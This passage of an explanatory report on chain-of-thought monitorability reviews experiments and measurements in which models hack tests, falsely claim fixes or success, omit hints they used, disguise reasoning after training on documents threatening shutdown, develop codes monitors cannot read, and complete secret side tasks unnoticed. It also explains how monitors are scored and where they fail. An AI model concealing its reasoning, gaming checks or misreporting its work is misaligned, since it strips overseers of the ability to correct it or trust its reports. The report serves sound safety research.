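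Repairing the Qwen model mentioned earlier, which had learned to evade a monitor, changed how it behaved even more than how openly it reasoned. Cheating fell from 86.3% to 26.6% of attempts, and correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Undetected cheats fell from 85% to 17% of all attempts.

Bakker and Anwar distinguish two ways this could happen. In "revelation", the model keeps cheating but says so. In "replacement", it switches to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour. To see which had happened, they gave the repaired model's reasoning to the unrepaired model and had it write the code. The unrepaired model solved 47.6% of the tasks this way, compared with 12.0% from its own reasoning. The repaired model solved 48.2% from the same reasoning, so the change was mostly replacement. The unrepaired model could already write correct code, but seldom produced the reasoning that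 led to it. The method might do much less for a model that can't solve the tasks honestly.

The limit on drift made a large difference. Without it, the monitor caught 54.5% of the remaining cheats instead of 37.4%, but it also flagged 20.1% of the other attempts, and the model solved only 20.7% of the tasks. Even loosening the limit slightly, from 0.4 to 0.5, raised false alarms from 3.9% to 14.9% on average. Bakker and Anwar chose 0.4 by checking the monitor's detections and false alarms during training, which requires labels. The reward doesn't require labels, but a developer without them would have had trouble choosing the limit.

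For the third repair, they reproduced an experiment by Reilly Haskins, Bilal Chughtai and Joshua Engels. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents taught gpt-oss-120b to conceal a fictional company's product defects from customers. Further documents described a monitor that checked the reasoning for signs of concealment, and a threat to shut the model down if it found any. The model began to disguise its reasoning, even though the documents contained no examples of this and no reward was applied to the chain of thought. For example, it would note that no public advisory listed the defect and conclude that the answer was no.

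The reproduced model denied real defects in 55.6% of cases, and a monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. After the repair stage, the model denied them in 24.5% of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials with fewer false alarms. The denial rate varied widely between runs and had been lower partway through training.

An intermediate version of *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* argues from results like these that not optimising the reasoning may not be enough, because ordinary stages of training can damage it by accident. The synthetic-document experiment supports this well, since hiding the reasoning from every grader would not have prevented the damage. This doesn't mean that penalising bad thoughts is safe. Bakker and Anwar present their method as an addition to protecting reasoning from direct pressure.

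### Models that had not been degraded

The same training also helped somewhat when nothing had gone wrong. Bakker and Anwar trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on three collections of harmful requests. A monitor then predicted from partial reasoning whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, rose from 60.5% to 70.2% on one collection and by three to five points on the other two. Unsafe responses became less common on two of the collections and slightly more common on the third.

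The original gpt-oss-120b's monitorability score on the science questions rose only slightly, from 3.79 to 3.84, while its median reasoning became 44% longer. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the main drawback was the extra computation.

The intermediate version also describes a test with Qwen3-32B on prompts that asked for harmful or deceptive actions, half of which contained clues that they were tests. Before training, the model mentioned in 11.8% of its chains of thought that it might be under evaluation. After training, it did so in 28.1% with a tight limit on drift and 7.2% with a loose one. Compliance with the harmful requests fell from 34.2% to between 5% and 12%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was voicing suspicions it already had or had become more suspicious, so the increase to 28.1% is not clear evidence of more complete reasoning.

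### Predictable behaviour and hidden motives

A chain of thought can predict an action perfectly and still misstate the reason for it. In the basket example, the disguised reasoning predicts the edit as well as the candid version does, so the information reward does not favor either. It could also reinforce the loan model's remarks about an applicant's approaching retirement, which predicted rejection without revealing the role of nationality. Anwar and colleagues' theory assumes that a monitor is looking for some property of the output. They acknowledge that the theory may not cover properties of the process that produced the output, or of the model itself.

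Models might also learn to exploit the new reward, most obviously by copying the output into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues reply that copying helps only if the other attempts lead to different outputs, because otherwise the reasoning in those attempts also predicts the output. On the Lean task, 53% of the chains of thought from the model trained with the reward contained the whole output, compared with none from the model trained with the accurate grader. But the first model seemed to be writing and revising drafts, and removing the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two points on every task.

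As a harder test, the researchers told gpt-oss-120b in its training prompt that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of attempts. The researchers saw no meaningful difference in the estimated information, but the estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064, slightly more than the advantage of training on the information reward over training on the task reward with the ordinary prompt.

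The model could also develop a private code, which would be worse than copying. The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning that only the model understands scores as well as plain English. Anwar and colleagues looked for this in their equation task, where a 3-billion-parameter model earned extra reward if a monitor wrongly predicted that it would fail. They ran the task five times with the information reward added. In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor. In three, it wrote some mistakes into its reasoning and ignored them when answering. In the last, it developed a code that the monitor couldn't read and earned by far the highest information score, but its accuracy collapsed.

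The researchers suggest calculating the reward with another model's probabilities, which should make a private code useless, but they have not tried this. The October limit on drift discourages new codes, but it also preserves the meanings that the starting model already had, so it does not protect against an existing code.

The researchers' best reply for now is that current models are poor at using such codes. That is less reassuring for future models, and the largest model in these experiments had about 120 billion parameters. Bakker and Anwar leave open whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents, and whether the gains last after further training or under renewed pressure from a monitor.

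### Other practices that act on reasoning

Developers also shape reasoning for reasons unrelated to monitoring. A reward that depends on the chain of thought puts direct pressure on it, even if the grader only counts words.

| Practice | Direct pressure on reasoning? |
|---|---|
| Reward for a correct monitor verdict | Yes |
| Mutual-information reward | Yes, though it doesn't judge the wording |
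| Reward for readable or single-language reasoning | Yes |
| Penalty on the length of the reasoning or the whole response | Yes |
| Fixed cap on length, with no penalty below it | No, but the model loses reward if it runs out of room |
| Selecting fine-tuning examples by their reasoning | Yes, during selection |
| Paraphrasing the reasoning during training | No, unless a grader also reads it |

Illegible reasoning gives developers a motive for some of these practices. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of how developers of open models train them, notes that even GPT-5 has produced gibberish in its chain of thought. DeepSeek's language reward is a narrow remedy because it can't favour an innocent explanation over a guilty one in the same language. A language model asked to rate readability could favour the innocent explanation without anyone intending it, for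 instance by giving a tidy excuse higher marks than a confused but candid admission.

*On keeping chains of thought monitorable* mentions avoiding grading altogether by paraphrasing the model's reasoning and feeding the paraphrase back to it during training. The model then couldn't learn to rely on strings such as "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", because the paraphrase would not preserve any private meaning they had.

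Length penalties can remove information that a monitor needs, even though they appear neutral. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. When Bakker and Anwar compressed gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, they penalised long responses only if every attempt at a question was correct, but accuracy on AIME still fell from 77.9% to 58.8%. Controllability also rose, though it stayed low. The compressed model followed 9.1% of instructions about its reasoning (about 6.1% after adjustment for the shorter text), up from 3.2%.

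Selecting fine-tuning examples is harder to classify, because the pressure on the reasoning comes before reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the reward model that filtered the examples could read their reasoning, but the one used later in reinforcement learning could not. When DeepSeek prepared fine-tuning data for R1, it discarded examples with mixed languages or long, unbroken paragraphs. Filtering acts like a reward of 1 or 0, so discarding examples whose reasoning admits to cheating carries the same risk as penalising them.

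Hiding the reasoning from the later grader limits this pressure to the selection stage, so the model can't keep adjusting its wording in response to the filter's decisions. But the model starts reinforcement learning with the habits it learned from the selected examples, and an output-only reward may reinforce them. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* showed that such a reward can also cause spillover. The filter's criteria therefore matter a great deal. Discarding reasoning that misstates a safety rule mainly corrects the model's knowledge of the rule, whereas discarding reasoning in which the model admits to breaking the rule may teach it not to admit this.

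## Measurements of released models

Most of the experiments so far used small models or rewards that researchers designed to cause problems. Measurements of released models show how informative reasoning is when a developer is building a product and aims to keep the reasoning away from the grader. The results in 2025 were mixed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was less informative to monitors than its predecessor's, and the causes are still disputed.

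### Hints that models used without saying so

In April 2025 Anthropic ran the exam-note test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, adding hints to multiple-choice questions. It counted only the cases in which a model used the hint. The hints were either right or deliberately wrong. Some were innocuous, such as a line of metadata containing an answer, while others were meant to be more troubling. In one of these, Anthropic told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, gave it the answer, and let it decide whether to use it.

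Claude disclosed the hint in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%. For the class of hints that included the unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average much longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it for brevity. They tended to disclose less on harder questions. The gap between the two models is poor evidence about the effect of grading reasoning, since one of R1's rewards depended on its reasoning, and Anthropic had ruled out character training on Claude's reasoning but not other training on it.

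Anthropic suspected that disclosure was low because the models hardly relied on their reasoning for these questions. It therefore trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the result. Disclosure rose at first, by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another, but soon levelled off. It never exceeded 28% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or 20% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Xiong and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in small open models, where most of the gain came early in training.

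In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for picking the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In one example, a model was given a question about which food or condition raises the risk of cancer, with a hint that the answer was fish. The model argued at length for fish and never mentioned the hint.

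OpenAI's model cheated far more openly in Baker and colleagues' baseline run. One difference is that a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, and Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were too easy to require written reasoning. The percentages are also dated, since they describe two models from early 2025 answering quiz questions with planted hints. The test design remains more useful, and OpenAI included it in a much larger set of tests.

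### Three ways to establish what a model did

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each, a monitor (usually GPT-5 Thinking) reads some of what a model wrote and answers a question about what the model did. The researchers score the monitor against the right answer, which they have three ways of getting.

Intervention tests work like Anthropic's tests with hints. The model does a task with and without some extra information, and the researchers see whether its answer changes. In one test, the model diagnoses patients from anonymised records, and the extra information is the patient's own opinion of what is wrong. In another, the model gives advice on money or parenting, and the extra information is a fact about the user, such as their gender, stored in the model's memory. The researchers tell the monitor that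 the model received the extra information even when it didn't, so the monitor has to find signs of influence in the model's text.

Process tests use problems with few known solutions. One question gives the average lifetime of a muon, a short-lived particle, and the distance it travels in a laboratory before it decays, and asks for its speed. Experts listed three ways to solve it, each relying on particular results from relativity. A model that solves such a problem almost certainly used one of the known solutions, and the monitor has to find that solution in the model's reasoning.

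Outcome-property tests use facts that researchers can establish from the output. For example, some coding tasks have tests that no honest program can pass, so a model that passes them must have cheated. In one transcript, the model considered replacing the function that measured time and wrote that this was "arguably cheating". In another, the model hacked the tests and told the user that it had made the fix, but its reasoning contained no sign of anything wrong.

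### Scoring the monitor

OpenAI's score is called g-mean², because it is the square of a geometric mean:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cheats that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest attempts that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of cheats and doesn't flag 80% of honest attempts scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags attempts by coin toss scores 0.25.

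More familiar measures depend on how often a model cheats, which differs between models and changes during training. Suppose the monitor with the score of 0.72 reads 1,000 attempts from each of two models:

| | Model that cheats 500 times | Model that cheats 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats caught | 450 | 45 |
| False alarms | 100 | 190 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 19% |
| g-mean² | 0.72 | 0.72 |

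The score correctly shows that the monitor reads both models equally well. But staff who followed up its flags on the second model would find that four in five were false alarms, so a monitor with a good score can still be impractical to run.

Intervention tests need a correction, because nobody can tell whether a hint caused any one answer. Suppose a model without a hint guesses among four options and picks a particular one 25% of the time. With a hint towards that option, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the option in 85% of cases. The researchers observe only the 25% and the 85%. They can infer that the hint caused at least

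$$\frac{0.85-0.25}{0.85}\approx 71\%$$

of the hinted answers, although the true share is 0.80 ÷ 0.85, or 94%. A monitor gets full marks for its true positive rate if it flags 71% of these answers, and half marks if it flags about 35%. It could therefore miss a quarter of the answers that the hint really caused without losing anything. The complete formula for these tests is the one Xiong and colleagues used.

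Process tests have no true negatives, because a model with a wrong answer may have chosen a valid method and then made an arithmetic error. The researchers set the true negative rate (TNR) to 1 for these tests, which somewhat inflates their scores compared with those of the other tests.

### What the tests found in 2025

A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the actions and final answers, and a monitor with access to everything generally did best. Scores rose as models reasoned longer, and were generally low when models wrote little reasoning or the monitor couldn't see it. OpenAI concluded that most models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

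Comparisons between companies are less reliable. On the tests that needed no tools, OpenAI's o3-mini best combined short reasoning with high scores, followed by GPT-5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest when the monitor read only its reasoning, though relatively high when it read only the answers. But every monitor was an OpenAI model, which may be better at interpreting other OpenAI models. The comparison excluded the newer Claude and Gemini models because their developers gave outsiders only summaries of the reasoning.

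The monitor's clearest failures came from tasks where the tools or some vital information were missing and the model claimed to have done the work anyway. A false claim of success takes no planning, so the model didn't need to write about it. In the other outcome-property tests, the researchers looked for cheats that the monitor had missed and found only cases that seemed mislabeled. These results fit the argument that reasoning is most revealing when the model needs it.

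OpenAI also compared models of different sizes. A developer can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer and performs almost as well. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power when it runs, which is another form of the monitorability tax that Baker and colleagues described.

Reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability on average. OpenAI tested successive versions of two frontier models in training, early forms of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, monitorability rose considerably at the start and then mostly held steady, though Codex Max dipped markedly halfway through. The scores largely followed the length of the reasoning. o3 became harder to monitor on three artificial tests, in two of them probably because it had started to reason more briefly on those questions. The third fall seems to have come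 from a fault in the scoring. The information added in that test had almost stopped influencing the model's answers, so the monitor had little to detect except noise. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data the following April in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, with a new way of filtering out such cases.

To check whether the tests could detect damage, the researchers trained two models in ways meant to cause it. They rewarded one, about the size of o4-mini, for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, roughly the reverse of Bakker and Anwar's information reward. Its scores fell sharply, mostly because its reasoning became much shorter, in some cases just a single filler word such as "Weasel". They penalised the other model for mentioning three specific topics, including reward hacking. It did slightly worse in the impossible coding tasks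 and about the same in the other 12 evaluations.

The researchers suggest that the penalty had little effect because the three topics seldom came up in training. They also suggest that accidental pressure on a narrow topic may not teach a model to obfuscate everywhere. An average score could still hide a narrow effect, because an average over 13 evaluations would hardly move if one of them got slightly worse. A developer with no test for the affected topic would also miss it.

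Two months earlier, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had reached a similar overall conclusion by a simpler method in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had a language model rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to arrive at the same output). Several frontier models received high ratings on difficult benchmarks. The method needs no planted hints or impossible tasks, so developers can apply it to any reasoning they already have. It measures how models reason by default, and they recommend using it alongside tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

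At the end of 2025, the evidence mostly favoured leaving reasoning ungraded. OpenAI's researchers wrote that the trends they had measured gave no particular reason for worry, but stressed that two training runs were too few to be conclusive.

### How well models follow instructions about their reasoning

In March 2026 OpenAI published its study of controllability. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by taking questions from five existing benchmarks and adding an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words that the problem naturally calls for, or end each sentence with a given word. A model's controllability is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

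All 13 models scored poorly, between 0.1% and 15.4%. They generally understood the instruction, and often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued anyway. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a post about the same research, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 61.9% of instructions about its output but only 2.7% of those about its reasoning.

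Larger models had somewhat more control. Models had less control on hard problems, when they reasoned for longer, and after more reinforcement learning. In one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, controllability fell to less than a tenth of its starting value over a training run on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. The researchers searched automatically for prompts that would increase control, but the prompts they found worked poorly on new kinds of instruction.

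OpenAI took low scores as a good sign, arguing that a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning probably can't keep a plan out either. This evidence is indirect because the tests measure how well a model follows a user's request, and a model with its own reason to hide something might do better or worse. OpenAI also admitted that it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It promised to report controllability for future frontier models as an early warning.

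OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, compares three of the company's models on chains of thought of similar length, because short ones are easier to control. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two of the models itself.

| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed, OpenAI's test (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
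| Instructions followed, institute's test | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of mathematics solved without written reasoning, institute's test | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The increase in the first row is very large, and it held for all eight types of instruction and all three question sets that OpenAI used. The row isn't directly comparable with the range from March, which covered reasoning of any length.

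Two examples show what changed. In the first, each model had to answer a physics question while alternating capital and lowercase letters in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing how to comply but did not do so. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly used symbols instead. Astra wrote out the physics in alternating letters from the first word. In the second example, the prompt contained a question about a nickname and an instruction to think about anything else. The two older models discussed the instruction and named a candidate answer. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window in its reasoning, and still gave the right answer.

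In the second example, Astra probably recalled the name without needing to write anything, rather than using a hidden code. OpenAI reports no evidence that the model can conceal reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. The reasoning in the first example stayed readable, so neither behavior would stop a monitor from following a long calculation. However, the examples show that Astra has far more control over what it puts in its reasoning than any model tested in March.

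### Shorter reasoning from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also ran its monitorability tests on Astra. Monitors did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, whether they read only the reasoning or everything. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were often very short or empty, and they left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a monitor scores 0.5 on short reasoning and 0.8 on long reasoning, whichever model wrote it. If an older model reasons at length on 80% of tasks and a newer one on 30%, their average scores are 0.74 and 0.59. The newer model's average is lower because it writes long reasoning less often, even though its reasoning reveals as much as the older model's at any given length.

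Three of the tests followed roughly this pattern, and the gap between the models mostly closed when OpenAI compared long chains of thought with each other. The gap did not close in the diagnosis test with the patient's opinion or in a test of destructive actions. In the diagnosis test, the opinion changed Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning presented the diagnosis as if the model had reached it independently, much as the models in Anthropic's hint experiments had done.

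In the impossible coding tasks, Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol when both reasoned briefly. OpenAI attributed most of this to the monitor's threshold for flagging a cheat, and the rest to Astra's mild euphemisms. Sol's reasoning openly described bypassing a restriction, while Astra's tended to describe the same trick as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI didn't regard this as proof of deliberate obfuscation. The earlier basket example shows the same problem, since "The expected value looks out of date" is also a milder description of a cheat.

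In the patient-opinion test, however, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, even though its reasoning revealed the influence less often. Someone reading only the answers would have thought Astra was the more candid model. Disclosure in the output is useful, but developers can grade it directly, so it can't serve as the independent check that ungraded reasoning is supposed to provide.

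The monitor in these tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may interpret its own writing more easily than Astra's. That could explain part of the gap, but it would hardly explain empty reasoning. The institute found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models and more often used phrases with no clear meaning, though staff could still generally follow the raw reasoning. Preliminary evidence suggested that the text might become harder to read in the later turns of multi-step tasks. The institute had little time for testing, could not complete its evaluations of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

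In December, the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), said that some of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures for how often models leave content out in this way in ordinary use.

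### More thinking per word

The best-supported explanation for the decline is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability on 43 benchmarks and expresses it as a time horizon. A model with a ten-minute horizon succeeds half the time, with no chain of thought, on tasks that typically take people ten minutes. The model's own time on those tasks may be different.

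The institute's horizons of this kind for competition mathematics are 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The people used for comparison are students who do well in mathematics competitions. 凤凰网 reports that by December the institute's estimate for Astra was about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 for any model it had tested before. The institute warned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. OpenAI also found a large increase in its own tests, including on tasks that required an immediate numerical answer and so left the model no room to write out its working.

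This ability would explain the shorter reasoning, because a model that needs fewer written steps can reach a rewarded answer with less text. It may also explain part of the rise in controllability. If the model doesn't need the text to find the answer, it can fill the text with whatever the user asks for, as it did with the desk and the mug. A model that computes more for each word may also have capacity left to follow an awkward rule about letters. OpenAI found that controllability had risen together with the ability to work without written reasoning, but this correlation doesn't show whether one caused the other or something else caused both.

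Redwood Research also argues that written reasoning keeps a model's thinking close to the human text it learned from. A model that reasons mostly internally might drift away from human patterns of thought, and the text it still wrote would then be a worse guide to its internal reasoning.

None of this requires training pressure on the reasoning. It bears on the first premise of the case for ungraded reasoning, that a model has to write down its thinking on hard tasks, because more tasks now count as easy. Tomek Korbak, who worked on these measurements at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence and ruled out direct pressure and changes in architecture as causes. But a jump in intelligence results partly from choices that a developer makes.

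### Recurrent depth

One such choice is recurrent depth, a looped design that lets a model run more steps between words. Astra reportedly uses it only to a limited extent, but after the news some commentators called for shared limits on its use.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability, but that statement does not cover the other thing that changed, the ability to reason without a chain of thought. OpenAI found in its November study that some architectural changes improve this ability. Recurrent depth could therefore have made Astra's reasoning shorter even if it had no effect on how well the model controls that reasoning. Korbak's broader denial covers this possibility too. Testing it properly would take two versions of the model that differ only in the number of loops.

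*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to measure monitorability in open looped models. When a model's number of loops can be changed, the researchers vary it and measure monitorability at each setting. Otherwise, they compare the looped model with an ordinary one that has about the same number of parameters and layers. Few open looped models can reason well, because developers have released most of them before any reasoning training. Results from such models may not apply to a system like Astra, in which recurrent depth is one of many components.

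### Reinforcement learning and model-written data

In the March study, reinforcement learning reduced controllability more than tenfold in OLMo-3-7B, which suggested that it protected against controllability. In Astra, however, controllability increased as reinforcement learning went on, which OpenAI had not seen in its previous models. The November study confirmed that reinforcement learning can increase controllability.

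The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because OLMo-3-7B is a small model trained only on mathematics, which doesn't reward a model for following odd requests. A frontier model trains on a wide range of tasks. Many of these presumably reward it for following instructions in its output, and spillover could make it follow them in its reasoning too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% in its output, which suggests that the transfer was weak in earlier models. It is unclear why the transfer became strong in Astra, and OpenAI says it is still investigating.

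A flawed reward might also reduce monitorability without affecting controllability. Yan and Hewitt found that models trained on rewards that contradicted their instructions seldom mentioned what they were really doing. They add such rewards to the suspected causes, which already included pressure from monitors, accidental grading, internal reasoning and spillover. This explanation fits the patient-opinion test fairly well, since the model there also followed an influence that it didn't mention in its reasoning. No published evidence connects this mechanism to Astra's training.

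Another possible cause is training on model-written text, which the November study found can increase controllability. One plausible reason is that such text contains a lot of writing done to instructions, including reasoning that a model was told how to present. A model trained on it may learn to write its own reasoning for a reader. If so, the damage could pass from one generation of models to the next, even if no grader reads either generation's reasoning.

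Text about monitoring could matter too, whoever wrote it. In the experiment that Bakker and Anwar reproduced, gpt-oss-120b began to disguise its reasoning after training on documents that described a monitor and threatened a shutdown. Those documents were synthetic and explicit, and ordinary articles about AI safety are a much weaker stimulus. But there are far more such articles than in 2024, and a developer who filters its graders carefully may not think to filter the articles.

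### Pressure that nobody noticed

OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place, a slightly weaker phrase than the one it uses about architecture. Some caution is reasonable, because OpenAI had already discovered accidental grading in several earlier models. It found no clear loss of monitorability in those models but couldn't exclude effects that are harder to measure. Comparing the three models helps only a little. GPT-5.5 was not accidentally graded and had very low controllability, as one would expect if grading raises controllability, but it differed from Astra in many other ways.

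In the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the company's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing", partly because a model's reasoning now blends with communication that developers supervise. Pressure on the reasoning from this supervision would not count as an accident.

An agent that works for hours doesn't think once and then answer. It produces a long alternation of reasoning and output,

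$$z_1,\ y_1,\ z_2,\ y_2,\ \ldots,\ z_n,\ y_n,$$

where the outputs may be progress reports to a user, requests to other agents or notes for later. Suppose a developer rewards progress reports that are clear and reassuring. No grader reads $z_2$, but the model writes it directly after one graded message and directly before another, often about the same subject. The style of the messages could easily seep into it. The agent may also move some of its planning into the notes, where the grader can read it, and then the distinction between reasoning and output no longer corresponds to a distinction between private thinking and public speech.

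The definition of ungraded reasoning doesn't settle such cases. A developer could hide every $z$ from all graders and still supervise much of the text in which the agent thinks. Marking some of that text off limits to graders would help only if the agent had a reason to think there.

The competing explanations call for different remedies. A developer can repair a leaking grader, remove some model-written data or use fewer loops, and then check whether the reasoning recovers. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future training runs. If most of the decline comes from better prediction of text, which the November study linked to stronger reasoning without a chain of thought, the developer would have to make the model less capable to undo the decline.

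## Accidental grading of reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally let some graders read the reasoning of released models during reinforcement learning. These accidents provide rare evidence of how weak, occasional pressure affects a frontier model's reasoning, though they were not designed as experiments.

### Leaks in Claude's training

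Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes the largest reported leak, which occurred during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected training environments involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

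A grader can receive the reasoning without using it. For example, a program that compares a number with the right answer ignores the extra text, but a preference model, trained to score responses as people would, might give a lower score because the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Anthropic wrote that preference models were among the affected graders in some cases, but didn't say how many.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes two earlier incidents. In the first, Claude Opus 4's reasoning also reached its graders, apparently because Anthropic was unclear about how much of a priority it was to prevent this. Redwood credits Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with clearing up the confusion. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card to clarify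 that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought. In the second incident, a separate technical error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to its graders. The error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, but they were concentrated near the end of training, and Redwood thinks even so few could plausibly have changed the model's behaviour.

The leaks weaken a precaution that Anthropic takes elsewhere. The company treats its monitoring of training, its audits and its monitoring of deployed models as a held-out test set. When one of them reveals a problem, staff recreate it in a small separate evaluation, test fixes against that evaluation, and train on a third set of data. This addresses the worry that developers who read reasoning and adjust training will select for reasoning that looks good. But the separation helps less if a faulty grader has already put training pressure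 on the text that the monitors read.

### How much damage Anthropic found

In April, Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the leak had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It thought the leak might have made the model better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without showing it, and Anthropic had several tests that were relevant to this.

In one of them, SHADE-Arena, a model must carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier Claude models almost never succeeded when they wrote long chains of thought. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, which Anthropic called a modest but notable change. On a similar private test that Anthropic considers closer to its own use of the model, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Opus, depending on the setting.

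In another test, each model had to keep a password secret while a second model tried to extract it over a long conversation. No recent Claude model kept the password reliably. Opus 4.6 did best, and Mythos Preview did about as badly as Opus 4.5. Anthropic also replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so it probably wasn't relying on private meanings in the text, at least in mathematics.

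Only the SHADE-Arena result points clearly to a change, and the leak is one possible cause. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than Opus 4.6, which might have helped it keep a secret. GPT-6 Astra later showed a far larger increase in control over its reasoning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading.

Anthropic also named two indirect influences on Mythos Preview's reasoning. First, early in training, the model learned to imitate transcripts from previous Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Second, Mythos Preview's messages to users occasionally include text that resembles its private thinking. Training that makes those messages more user-friendly may also make the private thinking more user-friendly and less informative.

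Anthropic revised its account in a second risk report in August. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes an estimate of 5.1% for Mythos Preview instead of the earlier 8%. The two numbers may count different things, since the August estimate covers only leaked episodes that Anthropic trained on. The August report also gives estimates for five other models, and Mowshowitz describes all the estimates as lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it had found more sources of leakage after believing it had removed almost all of them.

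According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believes that the leak substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, as reflected in SHADE-Arena, but sees no evidence that the reasoning became less faithful. Both could be true if the model left more out of its reasoning but accurately described what it included. The August conclusion is much stronger than the one in April, and the rise from about 0% to 3.8% can't support it alone, because a more capable model might have improved that much without a leak.

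### Finding a leak

Redwood Research argued that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the first technical error. It speculated that many groups at Anthropic build training environments in parallel and that nobody was directly responsible for keeping reasoning out of all of them. It thought reading 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received would probably have exposed the 8% leak, if the reader knew to look for reasoning.

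Such a check is very good at detecting large leaks. If 8% of episodes leak, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one that does. The table gives this probability, $1-(1-p)^{100}$, for the shares $p$ that Mowshowitz quotes from the August report.

| Model | Episodes with leaked reasoning | Chance that 100 random episodes include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
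| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

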